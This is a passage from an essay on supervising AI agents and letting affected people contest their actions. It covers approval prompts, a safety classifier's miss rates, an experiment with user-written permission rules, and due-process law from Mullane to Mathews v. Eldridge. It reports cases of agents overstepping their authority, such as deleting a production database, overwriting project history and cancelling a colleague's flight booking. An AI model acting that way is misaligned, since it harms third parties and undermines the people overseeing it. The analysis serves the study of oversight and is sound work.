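The same post also reports a less favourable catch rate. Anthropic had collected 52 real actions in which an agent tried to exceed its authority, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since strengthened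 the classifier, but judging what a principal has authorised is likely to remain harder than recognising a destructive command.

Some evidence from real work points in the same direction as the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Actions the user had not explicitly asked for caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the two groups of users may have differed because auto mode was optional at the time.

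Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims before relying on them.

Despite these results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, but the advice makes sense if users do something the testers mostly did not, such as checking which database a command will reach and whether a backup exists. The experiment showed that a stream of routine approval prompts is a poor safeguard, but it did not measure how often a careful review catches a dangerous action.

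### What plan rejections show

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything. They often disagree when the agent asks about its general approach in language they can follow.

But users may reject a harmless plan because it leaves out a feature, or because reading it made them realise they wanted something else. Nobody planted a harmful step in these plans and counted how many users noticed it, so the 39% is not a catch rate. Plans may also contain more to disagree with than single commands do, so users could reject more of them without paying more attention.

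The figure also doesn't show what makes people engage with plans. Users probably see plans less often than permission prompts, and plans contain more context. Any or all of these differences might matter.

A plan also covers only the actions the agent expects to take. The agent at PocketOS turned to deletion after a credential failed during a routine job, and a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion. Approving plans may well be a better use of a person's attention than approving commands, but a separate checkpoint would still have to catch any irreversible call the plan left out.

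### Rules written in advance

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would soon become the default in most Claude apps, although its published tests cover only Claude Code. Many users of those apps have never written software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment with 113 participants from outside the software industry.

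Each participant supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel arrangements. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven went beyond what the tasks required: the agent proposed to call the airport, buy $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages and announce the trip publicly. Every prompt described its action in plain language.

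Yan compared three permission designs. In one, 34 participants decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. In another, a model let eight actions run and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for each of the 44 participants to decide. The remaining 35 participants first set their own rules, choosing whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

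| Design | Prompts per participant | Overreaching actions blocked | Participants who approved deleting the timesheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18 | 59.6% | 12 of 34 |
| Screening by a model | 10 | 53.9% | 16 of 44 |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 on average | 39.6% | 17 of the 29 who were asked |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from model screening did not. The rules also saved little time. Participants who wrote them averaged 129 seconds, including the writing, compared with 142 seconds for those who answered every prompt, and chance could explain the difference.

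Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent is ready to act and is waiting for an answer. The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreaching actions. "Ask" rules sent 199 of these back as prompts, and participants approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so a person had approved at a prompt about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

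Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The spending category included both the airport ride that the user had requested and the lounge pass that nobody had mentioned, and "never" would have blocked both. A narrower rule, based on the amount or the recipient, might have separated them. But the breadth of the categories doesn't fully explain the choice, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where both actions overreached and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. When they wrote the rule, they had no way of knowing that both actions would overreach.

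It is less clear why participants with rules approved so much once the agent asked. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who answered every prompt. Selection explains part of the gap, since the most cautious people had written "never" rules and got no prompts in those categories. But participants with rules personally approved 133 of all 245 overreaching actions, including those they were not asked about, and that 54% is still well above 40%. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's study cannot test this, but it does show that participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led to a prompt for an action that the participant had said before the task the agent should never take, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

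Participants in all three designs reported a strong sense of control, and those with their own rules felt no less in control than the others. An organisation that asks users whether they feel in control of an agent will therefore learn little about how well those users are protected.

These percentages should not be compared with the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, because an overreaching action is not always dangerous. A principal can extend an agent's authority by approving the action, and some people may want the travel insurance, for example. The money and messages were also imaginary, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

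In the model-screening design, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it flagged instead of asking, none of the seven would have gone ahead, but it would also have blocked three actions that the user needed, including the ride to the airport. A person can tell that the ride is necessary, which is a good reason to ask, but may also approve deleting the timesheet.

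### Whether oversight legitimises what people cannot supervise

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, made a broader case against human review as a safeguard before AI agents were in common use. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that the evidence, including research on automation bias, shows that people cannot do what these policies require. An official may defer to a bad recommendation or override a good one for a bad reason.

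Green then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A policy that promises human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because the human appears to make it safe. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. This resembles the "accountability laundering" that Crawford describes, except that the blame falls on a person who had a formal duty to prevent the harm.

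Green's argument applies fairly well to agents. A company could truthfully tell its customers that a person approves every command, even though the approvals might catch only about one dangerous command in seven. After a disaster, its logs would show which employee had approved the command. Such an approval prompt is better than none if the company would have given the agent the same access anyway. Green's objection applies fully when the company grants that access only because it was promised oversight. In that case, giving the agent a narrower credential would have been safer.

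Reviewers may fail because organisations give them an impossible job, and fewer, better-prepared reviews might work. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises remarks in which Green himself mentions overseers' tight schedules and large caseloads. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research on job design, and recommends that overseers have the knowledge they need and a role they find meaningful. Wang, Li and Tian identify a technical way to reduce the number of reviews, in which software screens actions by risk and interrupts a person only for the serious ones. They knew of no production system that did this when they wrote in May 2026. Anthropic's auto mode now comes close, although its classifier often sends the agent to look for a safer method before anyone consults the user.

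The experiments support only part of this reply. Testers did better early in a session than after 50 prompts, which suggests that fewer prompts would help. But Yan's participants approved a larger share of the overreaching actions in the two designs that prompted them less often. For fewer reviews to work better, the improvement will have to come mainly from better evidence, more time and a reviewer who has reason to care. Neither experiment tested fewer reviews under those conditions, so the catch rate is unknown.

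Green doubts that better design can improve oversight enough, and proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

Well-prepared reviews may still work, but their supporters need to show that they do. An organisation could borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally place a harmless fake request among the real ones. The housing agency, for example, could add invented cases in which the agent had plainly misread the tenant's file, and count how many its officials sent back. This test would show only whether officials notice the kinds of error the agency thought to invent. They might still miss an error that depends on something outside the file, such as a letter the tenant sent but the agency never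 recorded.

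## What a person needs to contest an action

The tenant would know about that letter. If the agency had told them in time that it was about to stop their benefit, and why, they could have pointed out an error that its officials could not see. The people an action affects often know things that neither the agent nor a reviewer knows, so a challenge can catch mistakes that even a careful review misses.

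*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from a workshop on automated government decisions, defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) divides it into an accessible way to challenge, impartial review and effective redress. Organisations often offer something that looks like contestability but lacks one of these parts.

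An explanation is the most common substitute for a way to contest an action. Even if the gym had sent its customer an accurate account of how Andrew's agent cancelled their place, the customer would not have got the place back. Approval differs from both explanation and contesting, because it comes before the action and only the principal can give or refuse it.

A right of appeal is one formal way to challenge a decision, but people can't use it if they don't know the decision exists. Organisations may pay compensation after a successful challenge, but they also pay it to avoid one. If an agency wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, then returns the money but keeps the accusation on file, the claimant still has the accusation to contest.

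### Friendly's ten elements

American lawyers have a standard list of what a fair hearing may contain. It comes from Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, who was trying to work out what courts should require when the Constitution demands a hearing but doesn't describe one. Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, set out ten elements, roughly in order of priority:

1. an unbiased tribunal
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it
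3. an opportunity to argue against the action
4. the right to present evidence, including witnesses
5. the right to know the opposing evidence
6. the right to cross-examine opposing witnesses
7. a decision based only on the evidence presented
8. the opportunity to have a lawyer
9. a record of the evidence
10. written findings of fact and reasons

A hearing need not contain all ten. The Constitution always requires roughly the first three.

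Friendly was writing about hearings between a government and a person it had already identified, so he didn't need to ask whether that person was entitled to object. An agent's action can harm someone who had no part in the transaction, and that person first needs standing, the right to have their challenge heard. An agent can also finish its work long before a hearing takes place. For a challenge to have any effect, someone must be able to suspend the action until the hearing or remedy the harm afterwards.

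A person contesting an agent's action needs notice that reaches them, reasons specific to their case, access to the evidence, standing, time to respond, an independent decision-maker, suspension of the action and a remedy. A failure early in this sequence usually makes the later steps useless.

### Notice that arrives

The legal standard for notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York trust company had pooled 113 small trusts into a fund of nearly $3 million and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue the company for mismanaging the fund. The company notified them only through an advertisement that did not name them, printed in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks, which was all New York law required.

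The Court held that notice must be reasonably calculated, in all the circumstances, to inform the people concerned and let them object. It must contain the necessary information and give them reasonable time to respond. Justice Jackson wrote that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process", and that the sender should use a method that someone who really wanted to reach the absent person might choose. A newspaper notice was enough for beneficiaries the company could not trace, but the company had to send at least an ordinary letter to those whose addresses it had on record. It had already written to beneficiaries when it first invested their trusts' money.

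*Mullane* therefore requires the method of notice to fit what the sender knows, but it doesn't require the sender to guarantee that the notice arrives. In *Greene v. Lindsey* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this standard to evictions. Kentucky law let officials post eviction papers on a tenant's door, but the officials knew that people in the housing project often tore them down. The Court found this notice inadequate.

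An organisation whose agent acts on people can usually contact them, because the agent needs a name, an account or a booking to act on. But an agent normally reports to its principal, not to the people it affects. Andrew's agent told Andrew about the cancellation, and the gym presumably had the other customer's contact details but had not set up its system to use them. A message in an online account that its owner stopped using years ago is not much better, because it is more like the newspaper advertisement than the letter.

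Landau and colleagues want government agencies to give notice twice. An agency would first tell the public before it adopts an automated system, so that people can challenge the whole method before it harms many of them. It would later tell each person if an automated process decided their case or helped decide it, and give enough detail for the person or their advocate to know what they must show to contest the decision. They draw on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare case in which the Supreme Court required that the opportunity to be heard suit the capacities and circumstances of the people being heard.

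### Reasons a person can answer

A notice can fail to give a person the information they need to contest a decision. *Position* (Rane, 2025) describes *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a class action for adults with developmental disabilities whose aid budgets Idaho had cut. The state's software calculated each budget with a statistical tool and then generated the notice. A person could hardly tell from the notice why their budget had fallen, and the court held that Idaho had violated due process. It also rejected the state's claim that the tool was a trade secret.

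The court case revealed that the tool's makers had used only 733 data points and discarded more than half of the data on past participants. It also revealed that the state itself estimated the tool would give 15% of people too small a budget. Nobody could have discovered this from a single notice, even a well-written one.

Landau and colleagues list several ways an automated decision can go wrong. The person affected is well placed to spot a false or missing fact about themselves, but is much less likely to detect that the training data was biased, that a programmer misread the law, or that an official misunderstood the system's recommendation. Some systems also make a certain proportion of errors even when everything works as intended. Giving people reasons specific to their case helps them find errors of fact, but other kinds of error often appear only when a lawyer or researcher compares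 many cases.

Rane concludes from cases like Idaho's that current AI cannot guarantee due process and should not make decisions that require it. Even a large model's developers cannot fully explain why it produced a particular output, so greater transparency would not supply the missing reason. This objection is strong when the action rests on the model's own judgement, such as a score for how risky a person is, but weaker when a rule and a few facts should settle the matter. The tenant needs to know which condition the agency thinks they failed to meet and which document shows it. If the document does not show that, the decision is wrong however the model reached it.

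This answer to Rane works only if somebody checks the stated reason against the file, since a model can generate a plausible reason for a decision it reached in some other way. It also means giving up uses where no such reason exists. Landau and colleagues accept that some techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and say agencies should not use them where people need to be able to contest the result.

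### Evidence and the Houston teachers' scores

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) shows why a person may need more than reasons. The district rated teachers partly by a score meant to measure how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and it used low scores as a ground for dismissal. A private company, SAS Institute, calculated the scores with secret software, so neither the teachers nor the district could repeat the calculation.

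Suppose a teacher's score is low because the data links her to pupils from another class. She can learn her score, read a general description of the method and tell a neutral hearing officer that she is a good teacher. But without the pupils' data and the formula, she can't show that the score is wrong, and the hearing officer can't check it. An expert who had both could recalculate the score and find the mistake. Keeping them secret therefore undermined most of the other elements on Friendly's list.

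The district accepted that scores could contain errors from bad data or faulty code. It would not promptly correct them, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others. The federal court ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, since they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. It rejected their separate argument that using the scores was irrational. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while nobody could verify them.

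The court did not think SAS had to publish its software. A company may keep its trade secret, and the public body can then stop relying on it for such decisions. Some European courts have gone further. Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a social subsidy. But she warns that disclosing everything can overwhelm people with technical material they can't use.

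This warning applies especially to AI agents, because a reviewer can learn very little about any one decision from a language model's code. The useful evidence is the record of the run: the principal's instruction, the documents the model read, the tool calls and their results, and the versions of the model and harness. If the harness condensed older text during the run, as Yue believed OpenClaw did, the record should include both the original and the condensed version. Otherwise the reviewer may see an instruction that the model no longer had.

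Landau and colleagues also recommend that a system be able to reproduce its decisions, so that the same inputs give the same result when someone challenges one. This is hard with agents because language models usually generate text with some randomness and developers withdraw old versions. But a reviewer with the full record can decide the case afresh without reproducing the original output. Repeated runs may still be informative. If an agent given identical documents refuses a claim in seven runs and grants it in three, the claimant has a good argument that the refusal was arbitrary.

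### Standing, time and an independent decision-maker

A principal normally has an account with the agent's developer and can complain there. An affected person may have no relationship with the principal or the developer. The gym customer could complain to the gym as a member, but had no obvious right to be heard by Andrew, OpenClaw's developers or Anthropic. Whether a private firm has to hear such a complaint depends on statute and contract. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that people who never used the agent must also be able to contest its actions, and that a customer should not need access to an employee's software to get a record corrected.

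To contest an action, a person should have to show some link to it, such as a booking or an account it changed. If anyone could freeze an action by objecting to it, a competitor could hold up a firm's orders indefinitely. An organisation can make the link easy to show by putting a reference number on the notice, which Shi and DiFranzo also recommend.

The time allowed for a response should depend on what the person has to do and how well they can do it. In the Idaho case, 39% of the people affected had no legal guardian to help them, and people with developmental disabilities could not manage the lengthy appeals process alone. A deadline that suits a lawyer would have been far too short for them. The organisation also has to keep its evidence for at least as long as people can object, but keeping everything forever would be excessive because agents' logs often contain private messages and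 other people's data.

Friendly put an unbiased tribunal first on his list. A person who can decide the challenge but answers to the manager who deployed the agent hardly qualifies. A second model that sees only the first model's summary hardly qualifies either, since it will probably inherit any mistake in that summary. Shi and DiFranzo look for a checker that is separate from the agent or uses meaningfully different evidence.

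Independence also means that the reviewer is not bound by the agent's criteria. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter account of the same workshop, gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". An automated system might assess this from a fixed set of factors. The claimant should be able to rely on a factor the system never considered, because the legal requirement is medical necessity, not a good result on those factors. A reviewer who only checks that the agent applied its factors correctly will miss the error of leaving out a relevant one.

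### Suspension and remedy

Even a successful challenge can come too late. The tenant could have won three months after the agency stopped the benefit and still have lost the flat. Suspending the action during a challenge prevents this, and whether to suspend it is a narrower question than whether a full hearing has to come first. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deleted databases, but only for Railway's customers, so the car rental firms that depended on PocketOS could not have used it themselves.

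Suspending an action has drawbacks, sometimes for other people. Holding a cancelled gym place open keeps the next person on the waiting list out of the class. If a bank suspends a suspicious payment, an honest recipient has to wait for their money. An organisation can reduce these problems by suspending only the step it can't undo. The housing agency, for example, could record its doubts about a claim and start an investigation while continuing to pay the rent.

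To remedy an action that has already happened, the agency would need to correct its own record and any copies it sent to other offices, and pay what it owed. Abiri argues that remedies should fix the rule as well as the individual outcome. Otherwise the agent may make the same mistake again, and only the people who complain will get it corrected.

Landau and colleagues suggest that agencies monitor the number of challenges, since a high rate may mean that the system is faulty and needs to be redesigned or withdrawn. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that the system works well or that few people found out about its decisions.

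### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. MiDAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules and contained no language model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided automatically whether they had committed fraud, and then collected money by intercepting their tax refunds and garnishing their wages.

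When MiDAS flagged a discrepancy, it generated a questionnaire, and claimants had ten calendar days to reply. According to an appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to return the form.

The questionnaires went only to claimants' online accounts with the agency. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that the system sometimes failed to send them and sometimes sent them to dormant accounts. MiDAS also examined claims from the previous six years, so it was questioning people whose benefits had ended and who had little reason to log in. Nothing else alerted them to the questionnaire, although the agency could find their employers and tax refunds when it wanted to collect. Notifying people this way looks much like the "mere gesture" that the Supreme Court condemned in *Mullane*. It was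 worse in one respect, because MiDAS treated a person's silence as evidence against them.

A later notice informed claimants of the fraud finding and their right to appeal, but it could still leave them guessing at the details. Martin, a claimant described in Northern Express (2025), had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks, and she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the figures did not match, and MiDAS classed the mismatch as fraud. Martin won after a year and a half, but she learned the details of the claim against her only at the very end. If the original letter had listed both sets of weekly figures, she could probably have explained the difference in a single phone call.

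The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and found no fraud in 93% of them. Its wider review found errors in 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of human review, but an error rate of 44% means that an employee's involvement did not make a finding reliable.

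MiDAS also shows that explanation achieves little by itself. A programmer could have stated exactly why the system accused any claimant, for instance because no form came back within ten days. The rules were transparent, so Rane's worry about models that nobody understands doesn't arise here. But the claimants still lacked notice, usable reasons and an independent person to decide their cases.

The courts were slow to provide a remedy. Three claimants sued the state, and Michigan law gave them six months from the event behind their claim. In 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals counted from the notices of fraud, which made all three too late. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling and counted from the date when the state seized their tax refunds or other property. That is a better starting point because a person is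 more likely to notice missing money than a message in an old account.

The state case ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS launched. The settlement covers about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency had wrongly accused far more people than that, but it had already reversed many other findings after its own review.

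Claimants who sued in federal court did less well. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let their due process claim against several agency managers proceed. But in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to let five claimants sue on behalf of everyone else. In June 2023, a divided Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, according to *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023).

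### Contestability in 63 public documents on agents

Michigan's claimants at least knew which agency to sue. Shi and DiFranzo looked for signs that people affected by AI agents would have a similar starting point. In August 2026 they published an audit of 63 public documents about agents, recording how clearly each one described various safeguards. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

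| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools an agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or a trace of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Where checkpoints come | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The criteria required a checkpoint to come before a consequential action, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. Contestability required a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain review or a remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review did not qualify. The only document that clearly met the contestability requirement was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, and it did not describe a working agent.

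These figures measure only what public documents describe, and undisclosed safeguards may well exist. An airline that uses an agent probably has a complaints department, even if no research paper mentions it. Many of the papers describe simulated tests with no real customers, so their authors had no reason to discuss appeals. The selection method also favours a high figure for tools, because Shi and DiFranzo included only documents that described at least one way in which software connects the agent to the outside world. They chose the documents for their detail instead of sampling them at random, and only one person did the coding.

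The gap between traces and contestability is still notable because the selection rule did not require documents to include traces. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but they rarely described how those people would find out about an agent's actions or object to them. Developers can copy many published designs for recording what an agent does, but very few for letting a third party challenge it.

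### A cancelled booking

Shi and DiFranzo use airline bookings as one of their examples to follow an action from permission to remedy. Suppose Maria has booked flights to Lisbon for herself and a colleague, Tom, under a single reference. Her plans change, and she tells her AI agent to cancel her Lisbon trip. The agent cancels the whole booking, including Tom's seat.

Maria gave permission to cancel only her own seat. But the airline's system accepts anyone who has the booking reference and a surname, so the agent was able to cancel both her seat and Tom's. It used a single tool call that contained the reference but not Tom's name. If the agent had asked Maria "Shall I cancel the booking?", she would probably have said yes. A useful checkpoint would have shown her both passengers' names. The airline could also have checked whether Maria had authority over each traveller, using its own records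 instead of the agent's description of the request.

Maria's agent has a log of her instruction and the call, and the airline has a record of the time and reference of the cancellation request, but Tom cannot see either. The airline sends its confirmation to the e-mail address on the booking, which is Maria's, and she sees the cancellation she expected. So Tom does not yet know that he has something to contest.

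Tom may find out when he tries to check in. By then the airline may have sold his seat, and a replacement could cost far more than the original ticket. The airline's staff can see that the customer cancelled, but it was Maria who cancelled, not Tom. They don't know that an agent made the request, or what Maria told it. Tom can ask Maria, but she never asked the agent to cancel his seat. She can complain to the agent's developer, which has no contract with Tom. The airline, Maria and the developer each have part of the evidence, but only the airline can give Tom a seat.

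The airline is therefore in the best position to make the action contestable, although it did not deploy the agent. It could write to every passenger whose seat a request would cancel, give them a reference number and a person to contact, and hold Tom's seat for a day to give him time to reply. The message would cost almost nothing, but holding the seat would cost more, particularly on a full flight, because the airline could not sell it in the meantime.

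## The Mathews balancing test

In cases about government benefits, American courts have had to decide whether a safeguard such as holding Tom's seat is worth its cost. The usual dispute is whether an agency must hear a person before it stops their payments, or may stop them first and repay what it withheld if it was wrong.

### Welfare payments in New York

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents on welfare. When they sued, the city could stop their payments without notice or a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his for refusing drug addiction counselling, although he maintained that he didn't use drugs. The city restored the money the day after he filed his complaint, but apparently nobody settled whether he used drugs.

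After the suit began, the city introduced a written procedure. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor then sent a letter giving reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. Afterwards, the recipient could still get a full hearing with an independent state officer, and back payment if they won. The Court had to decide whether the recipient was also entitled to a hearing before payments stopped.

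The Court held that they did. Welfare paid for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so a person whom the city wrongly cut off might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that someone struggling to get through the day is badly placed to fight a welfare office. Wrongly stopping the payments therefore also makes the mistake harder to correct.

The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but recipients had to be able to appear in person, give evidence orally, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they had one. An impartial official who had not taken part in the original decision had to decide based on the evidence presented and give reasons. The Court considered a written statement inadequate because many recipients could not write well, and writing did not let them adjust their argument to what the official thought important. It also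 considered it unsafe to rely on a caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them.

The city objected to the cost. Most recipients accepted a termination without challenge, and the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing. The Court accepted that hearings would cost money but thought the city could limit the expense by holding them quickly. It also pointed out that the state had its own interest in paying the right people. Justice Hugo Black dissented because the government would have to keep paying people it believed had no right to the money. He also complained that nothing in the majority's balancing indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be". Six years later, the Court balanced the interests in a similar way and reached the opposite result.

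### George Eldridge's disability benefit

George Eldridge had worked as a railway labourer and then as a delivery driver. He began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain, and later turned out to have diabetes. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire. He replied that his condition had not improved and named his doctors.

The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge answered that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency kept to its decision. The federal Social Security Administration accepted it and told him in July that his benefit would end that month.

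Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider, then gone to an oral hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally to court. If he won, the government would pay him everything it had withheld. But a decision after a hearing typically came more than a year after payments stopped. He sued instead, relying on *Goldberg*. He agreed that the existing procedure would be adequate if the government kept paying until the hearing, so the dispute was only about timing.

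Two lower courts sided with him. The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to two and held that the government did not have to offer an oral hearing before it stopped the benefit.

### The three factors

Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote that working out what due process requires generally means considering three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect
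2. the risk of an erroneous deprivation of that interest through the procedures used, together with the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute safeguards
3. the government's interest, which includes the function involved and the fiscal and administrative burdens of the additional or substitute procedure

Powell reasoned that Eldridge's private interest was only in receiving the money without interruption, because he would get full back payment if he won. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. A disabled worker might have savings, private insurance or a spouse's wages, and could apply for welfare if these ran out.

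Powell thought an oral hearing would do little to reduce the risk of error. Disability decisions depended mostly on doctors' reports, and X-rays and laboratory results are easy to submit in writing. Welfare decisions more often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. The agency already gave recipients its reasons and a summary of the evidence, and let them respond. A recipient's representative could read the whole file, although the recipient could not personally see the medical reports.

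Eldridge's lawyer, Donald Earls, viewed the evidence differently. In the oral argument transcript for the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1975), he says that relatives and neighbours could describe a claimant's ability to work, and that anyone could see Eldridge was disabled. According to Earls, officials had stopped Eldridge's benefit twice before, and both times he had won it back at an oral hearing. If so, the agency had twice reached the wrong decision about him from the medical file. But Powell held that procedural rules should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so Eldridge's own history could not decide the matter.

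The government's main interest was saving money. Powell expected most recipients to request a prior hearing if the request kept their payments coming, whether or not they had a good case. The cost might ultimately fall on deserving recipients, because a welfare programme has limited funds. He also gave substantial weight to the programme officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures were fair.

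### The test as an inequality

Powell gave no formula, but he did write that the cost of an additional safeguard may at some point outweigh its benefit. This core of the test can be written as an inequality. A safeguard is due when

(p − q) × L > C

Here p is the probability of a wrongful action under the existing procedure, q is the probability with the extra safeguard, L is the loss from a wrongful action, and C is the safeguard's cost. The cost includes staff time and whatever is lost by delaying correct actions. The probabilities and the cost must refer to the same group of cases.

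Suppose an agency plans to stop a benefit for 100 people and is wrong about ten of them. Holding hearings first would catch six of the ten mistakes, which lowers the probability of error from 0.10 to 0.04. The hearings would cost an average of $150 per person, including benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Anyone who wins a later appeal receives the benefits that were withheld.

A wrongful termination might cost a person with savings $300 in interest and trouble, so the hearing is worth 0.06 × 300 = $18, and the agency need not hold it. A person who would be evicted before the money arrived might lose $10,000, which makes the hearing worth 0.06 × 10,000 = $600, four times its $150 cost. The hearing's value equals its cost when the loss is $2,500.

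The result may change when the agency has to make one rule for everybody. If 5 of every 100 people would face eviction, the average loss is 0.95 × $300 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $785, and a hearing is worth about $47 a person, which is less than it costs. Hearings for everybody therefore fail the test, even though each hearing for someone facing eviction would be worth $450 more than it cost. The agency could instead ask all 100 people about their rent and offer hearings only to the five facing eviction. Those hearings would be worth $2,250 more than they cost in total, so this rule would pass if asking cost less than $22.50 a person.

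The inequality omits some of what the Court considered. Powell counted as a benefit society's greater assurance that an action is just, but the inequality gives no value to a hearing that never changes a result. It also leaves out the deference he gave to officials. He took it as settled that a person must get some kind of hearing before *finally* losing property, and a high cost would not remove that requirement. The calculation helps to decide what the hearing should include and whether it has to come before any loss.

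Adding up the losses also hides who bears them. In the example, the agency saves $150 by skipping a hearing, while a tenant may lose a home. The inequality compares the two as though the same person received the saving and bore the loss. It also requires putting a figure on losses that have no obvious price, which the Court never tried to do.

### Counting the mistakes

The supporters of prior hearings pointed to how often recipients won on appeal. The government used much the same records to argue that mistakes were rare. Powell's opinion includes three rates:

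| Reversals counted | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At oral hearings | Reconsidered cases that people appealed to a hearing | 58.6% |
| At reconsideration and later | All terminations | 12.2% |
| After reconsideration | All terminations | 3.3% |

Both lawyers at the oral argument said that about 1,100 workers won at hearings. That was more than half of those who had a hearing, but a small fraction of the more than 33,000 whose benefits had been stopped. Solicitor General Robert Bork, arguing for the government, gave an even lower rate of 0.7%. He divided by all 150,000 disability determinations that year, though more than three-quarters of those were not terminations.

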